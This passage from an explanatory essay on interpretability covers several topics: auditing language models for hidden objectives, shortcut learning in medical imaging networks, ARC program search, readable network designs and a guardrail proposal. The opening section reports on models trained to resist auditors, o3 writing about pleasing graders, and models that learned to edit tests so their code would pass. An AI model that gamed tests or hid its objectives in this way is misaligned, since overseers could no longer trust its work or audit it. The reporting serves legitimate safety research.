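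The improved auditor scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the more powerful Claude Opus 4.6, and it almost never raised a false alarm. It came to rely on controlled experiments, varying one scenario at a time and comparing the answers, instead of pressing its targets to confess. What it learned also carried over to AuditBench, a 2026 collection of models with hidden behaviours trained into their weights.

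According to Rosu and Wang, AuditBench also found that the auditing systems developers use largely fail against models deliberately trained to resist them. In theory, a model could even have hidden behaviour that no efficient test can find.

### Planted objectives and natural ones

An objective that arises by accident may be easier or harder to find than a planted one. Researchers usually plant an objective with a short burst of training on a narrow subject, which leaves traces in the model's activations. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares a model's activations before and after such training on the first few tokens of unrelated text. The difference reveals the subject of the training, and adding it to the model's activations makes the model write text similar to the data used in that training. An auditor could therefore use these traces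 to find a planted objective, but the same method might find nothing if the objective developed slowly over a long and varied training run.

Experimenters can also state a planted objective in a sentence, so they know when an auditor has found it. Højmark and colleagues, by contrast, treat natural reward-seeking as varying with the situation. In ordinary conversation, for example, a model might rely on rough ideas about what satisfies users, but when it writes code it might reason about graders. An auditor who reported only one of these patterns would be partly right, and the experimenters would have no answer key to check for what was missing.

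People who plant objectives in a model often train it to hide them, but a model with an accidental objective may have had no such training. Some versions of o3 wrote openly about pleasing their graders. Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning suggests that a model punished for such statements might be much harder to audit.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has produced models that fall between the two cases. Its researchers rewarded gpt-oss-120b and another open model, Kimi K2.5, for code that passed tests, without checking how it passed. Both models learned to edit the tests. The researchers had made cheating possible but had not written an objective for the models to adopt.

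Højmark and colleagues measured both models with their contrastive method, using a conflict over two ways of writing lists in Python, a style choice unrelated to the cheating the models had learned. The average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi. Redwood's researchers already had the impression that gpt-oss-120b had internalised the training more than Kimi had. This agreement is mild evidence that the method can measure a goal nobody spelled out, though two models are a small sample and the researchers knew which goal to look for.

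## Medical images: accurate predictions nobody can explain, and what trust rests on

An auditor checking a language model for a hidden goal can usually describe the goal they suspect. But a network that reads medical images may rely on a feature no specialist has noticed, so nobody knows what to look for. The best-known example involves photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye.

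### A patient's sex in a photograph of the retina

Ophthalmologists knew of no visible sign in retinal photographs that distinguishes men's eyes from women's. Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors in Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, trained networks to predict sex, age, blood pressure and other traits from these photographs, using data from 284,335 patients. They measured how well the networks predicted sex by the *AUC*, the ranking score that Li and colleagues used for the parentheses networks. Here, the AUC is how often a random man gets a higher "male" score than a random woman, and chance is 0.5. The networks scored 0.97 on each of two groups of new patients.

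Other researchers have since trained their own networks and also found the signal, though it was usually weaker. *Gender Prediction for a Multiethnic Population via Deep Learning* reports an AUC of 0.94. *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography* (Munk, Kurmann and colleagues, 2021) reports only 0.80 with a mixed group of hospital patients.

The signal itself has been much harder to identify. Poplin and colleagues mapped the regions that influenced the prediction, and the maps mainly highlighted the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. However, the maps came from separate, smaller networks that were less accurate than the ones with the record scores. In the multiethnic study, photographs centred on the disc gave the best predictions, which supports the same location. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*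 also points to the fovea, the spot responsible for sharp central vision. Its network predicted sex correctly for 85.4% of healthy eyes but only 69.4% of eyes with a diseased fovea, although the two groups of patients may have differed in other ways.

Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery*, tried to go beyond locating the relevant part of an image and identify the feature itself. They altered photographs to make a network's "male" or "female" output as strong as possible, and noted what changed. The "male" versions gained thick vessels and a dark ring around the disc. The researchers turned these impressions into 14 measurements, tried them on 100 new photographs, and retested the nine that differed between the sexes on another 400. Five differences held up, including a darker area around the disc and more branches in the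 blood vessels in men.

These differences are candidates, but they are small. Delavari and colleagues express each as *d*, the gap between the average man and the average woman divided by the typical spread within each sex, and the values run from 0.19 to 0.30. If a measurement follows a bell curve in both sexes, a *d* of 0.30 gives an AUC of 0.58. Reaching 0.97 would take about 80 independent measurements of that strength. These five overlap heavily, since a retina with more branches also has more branching points. The 400 photographs also came from only 297 people, so the statistical tests somewhat overstate the evidence for these differences.

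In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023) automated the search for features. They trained an image generator to reproduce each photograph while preserving the classifier's output. They then changed the generator's thousands of internal settings one at a time, selected those that moved the prediction most, and showed the altered images to a panel of doctors, engineers and social scientists. When the classifier predicted sex, more visible vessels in the choroid, the layer behind the retina, pushed the prediction towards "male", the opposite of what earlier research had suggested. The panel suspected that this result was particular to the dataset, perhaps because of differences in short-sightedness or pigmentation between its men and women.

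In March 2026, Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2026), in *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, still called the features behind the networks' predictions elusive. They measure 42 properties of each photograph and combine them in a regression formula, which gets the sex right for 80.4% of people over 40. Women tend to have more oval discs, vessels that run closer to the fovea, and a greener colour around the disc. In children, the accuracy of predictions from such measurements rose from 56.3% at an average age of 8.5 years to 73.1% at 11.5. This increase fits the idea that sex hormones shape the retina, and is hard to explain as a quirk of the camera.

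Yamashita and colleagues compare their 80.4% with a network accuracy of 97%, but the 97% is an AUC. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.97 corresponds to an accuracy of about 91%. The measured features may therefore account for more of the signal than Yamashita and colleagues think, though the two figures come from different populations. Like a successful probe, the formula shows what information is present, but not whether the network uses it.

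### X-ray networks that recognised the hospital

Lang and colleagues also applied their method to a network that detects low haemoglobin, a sign of anaemia, from photographs of the outside of the eye. Paler blood vessels raised the prediction, as a doctor would expect, but so did thicker eyeliner. Anaemia is common among women of reproductive age, who are also more likely to wear eyeliner, so the make-up improved the network's predictions even though it has nothing to do with blood.

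Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) had already found a more serious case in chest X-rays. In *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, they trained a network to detect pneumonia using images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Its AUC was 0.931 on held-out images from those two sites combined, but 0.815 on images from Indiana, a site not used in training.

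The first clue was that it also did worse on each original hospital separately, scoring 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH ones, so a program could score well by ignoring the lungs and ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient. In about 73% of pairs of one patient with pneumonia and one without, the sick patient is from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from the NIH, so the program ranks them correctly. In about 25%, both come from the same place, so the program has to guess, and half its guesses are right. Its score would therefore be roughly 0.86, and Zech and colleagues measured 0.861.

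The researchers trained a network solely to identify which hospital an image came from. It was right for more than 99.9% of the images from Mount Sinai and the NIH. Heatmaps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left and right. But the token was not essential, because most regions of an NIH image were enough on their own to identify its source. Another network identified, without error in more than 6,000 images, whether a Mount Sinai patient had been X-rayed on a ward or in the emergency department. The researchers realised that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers only when they looked through the images by hand.

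None of this proves that the pneumonia network used the hospital as a clue, so Zech and colleagues tested whether it did. They assembled training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia in 5% of the patients in every set. They varied only how those cases were split between the two hospitals.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai and NIH | AUC on held-out images from both | AUC on Indiana images |
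|---|---|---|
| 5% and 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% and 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on the familiar hospitals and the worse it tended to do on the new one. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so its scores are imprecise, but the gap in the last row is far too large for that to explain. The original network did better in Indiana than networks trained on one hospital alone, which scored 0.725 and 0.756, but its score there was much lower than its test score.

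During the pandemic, developers repeated the mistake on a larger scale. They often took X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one source and X-rays of other people from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, showed that networks trained this way relied on such differences and failed in new hospitals. Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* describes how they traced the problem after scores dropped on new data. They used heatmaps, generated altered images and edited X-rays by hand. Some heatmaps highlighted the lungs, but others highlighted text, arrows or the corners of the image.

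Careful data collection can help. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes small networks, each built to detect one kind of shortcut. These networks detected differences in sharpness and contrast between the positive and negative images in COVIDx, a widely used public collection, but none in three collections curated by medical professionals.

### Why a held-out test cannot separate the two

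Poplin and colleagues tested their networks on two groups of patients, but both groups came from the same two sources as the training data, the UK Biobank study and the American screening service EyePACS. Their 0.97 is therefore the same kind of evidence as the 0.931 for pneumonia. Held-out images share the scanners, markers and mix of patients of the training images, so a rule about the scanner passes the test as easily as a rule about the disease.

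Other evidence separates the cases. The share of men was 44.9% in one retinal source and 39.2% in the other, so ranking the photographs by source would give an AUC of only about 0.51. Networks trained on other populations could also predict sex from retinal photographs. Retinas therefore very likely differ between the sexes, but any one network's rule may not work everywhere. The network that was less accurate on diseased foveas correctly classified 86.5% of UK Biobank photographs and 78.6% of photographs from an outside eye clinic.

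Testing at a new hospital would have exposed the pneumonia network's shortcut, but it does not catch every shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues warn that good results on outside data are not enough to show that a network relies on signs of the disease. Zech and colleagues give the example of collapsed lungs, which doctors treat by inserting a drain, so many X-rays of collapsed lungs show one. A network that had learned to detect drains would score well at any hospital with the same practice, but it would miss the patients who most need the diagnosis, because they have not been treated yet and have no drain.

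### What a heatmap leaves open

A heatmap, or *saliency map*, colours the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to the prediction. It is meant to show, for example, whether a network relied on the lungs or on a label in the image. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested whether such maps depend on what a network has learned. *The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote 2023), a philosophical study of medical AI, describes the design. As in the dead-salmon experiments, the researchers compared the results for a trained network with those for one with random weights. They also compared a network trained on correct labels with an otherwise identical one trained on shuffled labels. A map that explains the learned rule should change in both comparisons, but the maps from several popular methods hardly changed.

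Delavari and colleagues made their retinal heatmaps with Guided Grad-CAM, one of the methods that did poorly. Its maps can resemble a simple tracing of an image's edges, and the clearest edges in a retina are those of the optic disc and blood vessels, the same areas their heatmaps highlighted. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (2025) used the same method on diseased eyes and got different maps for the two sexes, emphasizing the central retina in women and the disc and vessels in men. Edge tracing alone would not produce that difference, so the maps probably carry some information about the network, but they are weak evidence that it relies on any particular anatomical structure.

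Even a faithful map shows only which part of the image the network uses. If it marks the optic disc, the network might be responding to the disc's shape, its brightness or the colour around it. Delavari and colleagues reduced this problem by using the maps to generate ideas, which they then tested on separate photographs. The X-ray researchers similarly used heatmaps to help decide which part of an image to edit. The altered images of Lang and colleagues do show what changes, but the researchers admit that experts sometimes could not describe the change.

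### Equal accuracy, different genes

Even if a method correctly reported which features a network uses, those might not be the ones that matter in nature, because of the Rashomon effect. In *Finding Multiple Interpretations in Datasets*, Chak and Anderson (2026) tried to build networks that predict equally well from different features. They used METABRIC, a collection of gene activity measurements from about 2,000 breast tumours, and ranked the genes' importance by the size of their weights.

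They first trained ten networks in the usual way. These largely agreed on which genes were important, and nine genes were in the top 25 of all ten. They then trained three more in sequence, penalizing a network whenever it gave high importance to genes that an earlier one of the three had relied on. The three lists of 25 had no gene in common. Yet these networks were right on 82.2%, 78.2% and 80.6% of the test cases, compared with an average of 80.4% for the first ten.

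Chak and Anderson conclude that the new lists were entirely different from those of the ordinary networks, but by their own count 26 of the 75 genes also appear in at least one ordinary top 25. The third network's weights were spread over far more genes than the others', so its top 25 describes it less well. Genes also tend to rise and fall in groups, so two networks that use different genes from the same group may be tracking the same biological process. The lists are good evidence against trusting a single ranking, but weaker evidence that the tumours have several unrelated explanations.

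### Reliability as a ground for trust

Doctors prescribed many drugs long before anyone knew how they worked. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that the same should be allowed for medical AI. Medical theories about causes are often incomplete or wrong, so a randomised trial is a better guide to whether something helps patients than a plausible explanation is. On this view, a hospital should check whether patients do better when doctors use the network, but it doesn't need to know what rule the network learned.

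Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, makes a more general case. To trust a system, he argues, is to expect it to fulfil a "contract", which specifies the inputs it will face, the tasks it must do and what counts as success. The useful quantity is then

P(the system fulfils the contract | the evidence about its behaviour).

Evidence can come from tests on unfamiliar data or from mathematical proofs. Shen concludes that being able to run the system at will is necessary and sufficient for trust, while understanding its inner workings is neither. Doctors rely on electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work, and people with a new pacemaker check their pulse at first but gradually stop.

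Grote objects to the comparison with drugs. If a trial includes the relevant groups of patients, doctors can often expect a drug to have similar effects elsewhere, but a network may fail at another hospital in the same city because the cameras differ. He cites a system for detecting diabetic eye disease that outperformed specialists in development but could not grade many photographs from a hospital in Thailand because the lighting was poor. That failure was at least visible, whereas the pneumonia network would have kept producing confident scores in Indiana.

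Shen's framework can accommodate much of this objection, because a contract can include other hospitals and tests can then cover them. But it is hard to know which tests to run. However many times Zech and colleagues ran their network on images from the two original hospitals, they would not have learned how it performed in Indiana. Shen accepts that people must sometimes judge a system without data from the conditions in the contract, and that interpretability can help when the contract is vague.

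Knowing the rule is most useful here because it shows which changes are dangerous. A camera with a different colour balance could ruin a retinal network's predictions if the network relies on the colour around the optic disc, but might make no difference if it relies on the branching of blood vessels. A hospital that doesn't know the rule has to test the network on every new camera, clinic and group of patients, and keep testing as they change. This is expensive but possible, and may be enough for a system that stays in one place. Grote himself says that transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for good performance in new settings. Like Rudin, he favours models with readable parts, though he doubts that very simple ones will be adequate for medicine.

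Part of the dispute is about words. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, argue that complexity doesn't make a network less explainable, since a full account of its calculations is still an explanation, however long. They argue that complexity instead makes the account harder for people to understand. The distinction is helpful here because a hospital choosing a camera needs an explanation its staff can use.

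### When explanations persuade without helping

An explanation people can follow may still do harm if it makes them trust a wrong answer. In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people classify reviews and answer law-school admission questions with advice from an AI system that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong, but their final answers were no more accurate than when they saw only the advice and the system's confidence in it.

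Grote cites research by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, who found that people had trouble spotting a simple model's errors even when they could see how it worked, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested the effect on 457 hospital clinicians, who diagnosed patients with acute breathing failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Advice from a standard AI model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when it came with heatmaps. The researchers also tested deliberately biased models, such as one that tended to diagnose pneumonia in patients over 80. Advice from these models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without heatmaps and by 9.1 points with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The biased models' heatmaps often marked irrelevant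 parts of the image, but most clinicians apparently did not take this as a warning.

These were written cases in an online survey, and doctors with training or more time might do better. The results also cover only particular kinds of explanation. They do not show that knowing a network's rule is useless, since developers who find a shortcut can remove it before any doctor sees the system. A doctor with a patient waiting, by contrast, has only minutes to interpret a heatmap.

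### What EU law requires

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, people can ask for meaningful information about the logic behind a fully automated decision that seriously affects them. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that a complex formula is not enough, because the person must be able to understand how the system used their data. Most diagnoses fall outside the rule as long as a doctor really makes the decision.

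The EU's AI Act goes further for systems it classes as high-risk, requiring providers to make them transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it properly. Providers don't have to recover the network's rule, and they can meet much of the duty with instructions that state what the system is for, how accurate it is and when it is likely to fail. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of AI's role in certain decisions that seriously affect them.

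The high-risk duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists by name, such as sorting emergency patients by urgency, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. In the Act as passed in 2024, those products included many medical devices. The right to an explanation covers only the listed uses, so it probably has little practical effect before December 2027, and a patient could not invoke it against diagnostic software that counts as high-risk only because it is a medical device.

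## Choosing a rule explicitly: program search and networks built to be read

In most of the earlier cases, researchers tried to work out a network's rule after training. Developers can avoid some of that work by building a system that writes its rule down, as symbolic regression does with formulas, or by training a network whose parts people can read. The most direct comparison of written and unwritten rules comes from coloured grid puzzles.

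### A puzzle that two rules solve

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, with one grid in each pair before some change and the other after it. The solver has to work out the change and apply it to a new grid, getting every cell right. The grids have up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours, and AI systems usually receive each colour as a digit from 0 to 9.

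In a simplified puzzle with one-row grids, suppose 2 5 8 becomes 5, and 1 1 4 6 6 becomes 4. Most people would say the rule is to take the middle colour. But another rule also fits: take the second-lowest digit among the colours that occur least often, or the only one if there is just one.

| Row | Use | Middle colour | Second-lowest of the rarest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 5 8 | example | 5 | 5 |
| 1 1 4 6 6 | example | 4 | 4 |
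| 9 6 3 | possible test | 6 | 6 |
| 7 2 5 | possible test | 2 | 5 |

The second rule is plausible. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 produced this rule for a real puzzle of the same kind and answered the puzzle correctly.

### Writing a program or giving the answer

Li, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, trained the same eight-billion-weight language model to solve ARC puzzles in two ways. In *induction*, the model writes a Python program that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. In *transduction*, it outputs the answer grid directly. They wrote programs for up to 160 puzzles and had other language models vary them to produce up to 400,000 training puzzles.

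Given a new puzzle, the induction model writes up to 20,000 programs. A computer runs each one on the example pairs and discards any that gets a pair wrong. This is explicit selection, and anyone can read the remaining programs. The transduction model also has to act on some rule, but it doesn't write it out.

In the first experiments, most of the puzzles that one model solved defeated the other. The pattern was stable across random seeds, so it came from the way of answering and not from luck in training. Programs did better at counting and at combining several ideas. Direct answers did better at perceptual judgements, such as whether a shape is more horizontal or more vertical. The researchers then trained larger versions and tested them on 400 puzzles, with two attempts at each:

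| Method | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Write a program | 38% |
| Answer directly | 43% |
| Use a program if one fits the examples, otherwise answer directly | 56.75% |
| Average person | 60.2% |

The direct method solved 29% of the puzzles without help and 43% with help, which included extra training on each new puzzle's own examples. The scores are consistent with the two methods overlapping on as many as 24% of the puzzles, more than half of each method's total, so their tendency to solve different puzzles may have weakened as the models improved.

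About 9% of the programs that passed every example still gave the wrong answer on the test grid, just as the second rule in the table would on 7 2 5. A majority vote among the programs that passed would have corrected about half of these cases. Writing the hypothesis down therefore does not remove underspecification, but it makes it easier to deal with, because someone with two programs that fit the examples can run both on new grids until their outputs differ, then read the code to see why.

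Searching through programs also takes a lot of computation. When Li and colleagues cut the number of programs from 20,000 to a few hundred, the induction model's score fell from 38% to 14%.

### The program is readable, its author is not

The computer checks a program in the same way whether a person, a neural network or a random process wrote it. The result of running a network's program on the examples can therefore be trusted without trusting the network. But the computer checks only the programs that the network proposes, so a better rule that the network never proposes cannot be selected. Which programs it proposes depends on an inductive bias in its weights that nobody has written down.

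*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) presents a solver that uses no neural network. It repeatedly alters programs and favours those that describe the examples most compactly. People can read every step of its search, and it costs a tiny fraction of a cent per puzzle. It solved 13.33% of the public puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to the original collection. Combined with a neural solver, it reached 31.53% in a 2026 competition.

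Other entrants did far better with neural networks. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that at the end of 2024 every leading system for the original puzzles combined induction with transduction, and that the best system using only one of them scored around 40%. On ARC-AGI-2, the winning competition score rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in December 2026, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). Some of the best systems still use written programs. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard, in which several copies of a language model write and test programs independently, and another copy inspects their solutions and revises the answers.

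The newest version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small video games with no instructions and no stated goal. The best language models scored 0.51% when it appeared in March 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% by September. Faisal gives 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 in December.

Explicit hypotheses seem to help the models themselves in these games. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against everything observed so far, and use it to plan. With this method GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games, compared with 13.33% in an ordinary test. Part of the gain came from replaying low-scoring games at a higher reasoning setting and keeping the better result. Better memory may also explain part of the gain, since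 a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, went from 70.3% to 100% when it could carry its reasoning from one move to the next.

### Correct grids from unintended rules

A model can get grids right without finding the rules the puzzle designers had in mind, so Beger and colleagues asked three models for the rule as well as the grid. They used the 480 puzzles of ConceptARC, a simpler collection in which each puzzle is based on one idea, such as "inside and outside". Given the puzzles as text and allowed to use Python, OpenAI's o3 got 75.6% of the grids right, slightly more than the 73% people got from pictures.

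The researchers then judged whether each rule captured the intended idea, fitted the examples in some unintended way, or failed to fit them. About 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or wrong rule, as did about 27% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's, about 19% of Claude Sonnet 4's, and about 7% of people's.

In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom shapes. Gemini's rule sorted the shapes by size, broke ties by the digit that stands for each colour, and removed the first two. This rule fitted every example but failed on the test grid. The digits are arbitrary labels, so renumbering the colours could change which shapes the rule removes.

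The comparison with people is somewhat unfair, because they saw colours and had no digits to mislead them. The researchers also could not classify the rules for about 19% of the grids that people got right. But the main finding is that o3's score overstates the share of puzzles it understood as intended, and this does not depend on the comparison.

Grid accuracy can also understate how often a model finds the intended rule. Working from pictures, o3 stated the intended rule for 40% of the puzzles but got only 29.2% of the grids right, because it often found the rule and then failed to apply it.

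These rules are self-reports, with the weaknesses seen in Claude's account of adding 36 and 59. Beger and colleagues found that the stated rule matched the accompanying grid in more than 90% of the cases they checked, but a single grid cannot show that the model used the rule, since other rules may give the same grid. When the researchers gave each model the same puzzles three times, its rules received the same rating every time for only 54% to 56% of the puzzles they could compare. A stated rule may therefore describe one attempt at a puzzle rather than a lasting property of the model.

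Testing a rule on many grids is more demanding. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles, each with three examples and ten test grids. A correct program would solve all ten test grids. The best open model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%.

The researchers also trained a small network from scratch on the puzzles, and it did much better with more examples. With three examples per puzzle, it solved all ten test grids for 2% of the puzzles, and with 24 it did so for 58.3%. One likely reason is that many wrong rules fit the first three examples, and the other 21 eliminated most of them.

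### A layer of named concepts

Program search suits puzzles with exact rules, but nobody knows how to write a readable program that predicts ordinary text as well as a language model does. Some researchers have instead tried to make part of a neural network readable. Their designs differ in what people can read, what must be given up to make it readable, and whether information can bypass the readable part.

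Steerling-8B, the language model that Madsen and colleagues built at Guide Labs, has a layer of named concepts just before its output. To create the names, the researchers had a language model tag millions of documents, grouped the tags into more than 33,000 concepts, and trained a further model to label the training text with them. Steerling then learned to predict both the text and the labels. Its score for a possible next word, y, is a sum:

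score(y) = contributions of the named concepts + remainder.

Suppose the word "goal" gets a score of 3.2, with 2.0 from "football", 0.7 from "match reports" and 0.5 from the remainder. Switching off "football" in this layer lowers the score to exactly 1.2. With an ordinary network, researchers would have to estimate this effect. Steerling also trains on text with words masked out, so it has learned to handle missing words, which makes it safer to measure a word's importance by removing it.

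The concept layer seems to reduce performance only modestly. On average, Steerling scored within about 10% of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. That comparison cannot separate the effect of the concept layer from that of less training, but the researchers also trained many smaller models with and without the layer. In those models, the layer reduced performance slightly, and the reduction did not grow with the amount of computation.

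Information can bypass the named concepts through the remainder. Training penalises the model for relying on the remainder, and the larger models in the study relied more on the concepts for their predictions. A subtler problem is *concept leakage*, in which a concept carries information not indicated by its name. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. The sum would still be correct, but it would mislead a person reading it.

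Even a layer without leaks would explain only the last step. It could show that "football" raised the score for "goal", but the billions of weights used to determine that the passage was about football would be as hard to read as in any other model. The researchers acknowledge this and limit their claim to particular questions about an output.

### Starting from a known algorithm

Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026), in *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*, started with a network that people already understood. They set its weights by hand to carry out the *scattering transform*, a standard method for describing textures such as brick or woven cloth. The method passes wave-like filters of different sizes and directions over an image, measures how strongly each responds, repeats this on the results, and averages over the image.

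They then trained the network on real photographs, with a penalty for moving away from the starting weights:

penalty = λ × (distance from the starting weights)²,

where a larger λ keeps the network closer to the original algorithm. They proved that, under certain conditions, a limit on the gap between training error and error on new images grows in proportion to the distance allowed and shrinks with the square root of the number of training images. A network that may move twice as far needs four times as many images for the same guarantee.

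With very little training data, this network beat every alternative tested, including the same design started from random weights, so being readable did not reduce its performance there. But on photographs of materials, the least texture-like of the four collections, a network with fixed filters and extra trainable layers did better once there was more data.

The algorithm is the whole network apart from a simple final classifier, so no information can bypass it. The risk is that training turns it into a different algorithm. The trained filters still looked like waves, but training could also make the network combine colour channels that the original method keeps apart. Zhang and colleagues claim only that the network "roughly retains" its interpretation.

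Networks with similar weights do not necessarily follow similar rules. In the hand-built network that learned from five rows, moving the third weight from 0.49 to 0.51 replaces the exactly-one rule with the odd-number rule. The researchers showed that, near the starting point, small changes to their network's weights cause only small changes in its scores. This makes a sudden change of rule less likely, though a small change in the scores can still reverse a close decision.

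### Networks with few connections

Gao and colleagues train weight-sparse transformers, in which each neuron has only a few connections. After training, they remove everything that a simple task does not need and study what is left. The networks do not start from a known algorithm or a list of concepts.

One of these circuits chooses the closing quotation mark in a line of Python. One neuron detects any quotation mark and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the line, where the model outputs the matching mark. Another circuit estimates how deeply brackets are nested by averaging over the preceding text. The researchers realised that a long passage would dilute this average, and they used this to make the model fail. Many people want interpretability to predict failures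 on unusual inputs, but few explanations of ordinary language models have done so.

Gao and colleagues estimated that a weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary model of the same ability. Every part of the weight-sparse model is sparse, so it has no separate unreadable path. But a circuit found with one set of prompts may be incomplete for others.

### Readable models for serious decisions

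In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that nobody should use an unreadable model for a high-stakes decision if a readable one does equally well. She criticised the practice of training an opaque model and explaining it afterwards. She argued that such an explanation must sometimes disagree with the model, because if it always agreed it could replace the model. If an explanation agrees with the model in 90% of cases, people don't know whether their own case is in the other 10%.

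Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It can draw on more than 100 pieces of information, and its formula is secret. On data from one Florida county, a computer search found a rule that was about as accurate. It predicts a new arrest within two years if the person

- is male and aged 18 to 20,
- is aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, or
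- has more than three previous offences.

This rule is readable, but that does not make it fair. A defendant could object that arrests depend partly on where the police patrol. The defendant could also object that the rule treats young men differently from young women, but could not make that objection without being able to read the rule.

Rudin argues more broadly that when many different models are about equally accurate, which is called the Rashomon effect, there is a good chance that at least one is readable, so it is worth searching for. She reports that for data in tables, where each column already means something to people, the most complex methods often do little better than simple ones.

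The main objection is that some tasks have no short rule. Breiman wrote in 2001 that accuracy and simplicity usually conflict, and that the most accurate methods of his time were the hardest to interpret. For example, a rule for translating French into English has to include tens of thousands of words and their uses, so it cannot be shorter than a dictionary. ARC puzzles and the arrest data are easier cases, because designers build the puzzles around short rules and nobody has found much in the arrest records that a short rule misses.

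Rudin accepts that images need something more complicated than a list of rules. She and her colleagues have built networks that classify a bird, for example, by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of training photographs. A person can see which parts the network matched. But the network measures similarity with features it learned, so it may match two wings because of their colour, their shape or the blur behind them.

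Whether a readable model is good enough is therefore an empirical question for each task. Rudin wants to require developers to answer this question before they sell an opaque model for serious decisions. That seems reasonable where the data come in tables and searching for a readable model takes little compute. The requirement is harder to apply to language models, because no readable alternative comes close to their performance.

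### Reasoning over written theories

Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, has proposed using explicit hypotheses to make much more powerful AI safe. He and his colleagues described the idea, *Scientist AI*, in 2025. The system would have no goals of its own. One part would propose theories that explain the available data, and another would answer questions by weighing what the theories predict:

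P(answer | question, data) = sum over theories of P(theory | data) × P(answer | question, theory).

Like Solomonoff induction, Scientist AI would keep every theory that fits the data instead of choosing one. An important use would be as a guardrail for other AI systems. Before another system acts, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action causes serious harm and block it if the estimate is above a limit.

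Keeping several theories makes the system more cautious. Suppose one theory has a probability of 99% and predicts a 0.1% risk of harm, while another has a probability of 1% and predicts a 50% risk. The combined risk is 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.5, or about 0.6%. If the limit is 0.5%, the guardrail blocks the action, whereas a system that used only the most probable theory would allow it.

However, a neural network would have to estimate these probabilities, because there are far too many theories to list. If the network gave the second theory a probability of 0.01% instead of 1%, the combined risk would be about 0.1% and the action would go ahead. Even if the theories were readable, their probabilities would come from a network whose rule nobody knows.

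Bengio and his colleagues expect the estimates to approach the correct probabilities as the network gets more computation and training. An exact calculation would also involve no motive to deceive. Both points concern the ideal that the network is trained to approximate. The network itself can be accurate on average and still make large errors on rare questions, which is a problem because a guardrail matters most in unusual situations.

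People could read the leading theories, compare their predictions with new data, and test whether the probabilities are consistent with one another, but they could not check a theory that the network failed to propose. When a program-writing model misses the right program for an ARC puzzle, it gets one puzzle wrong and the answer key shows the mistake, but people may not discover that a guardrail has missed the right theory until the harmful action has gone ahead.
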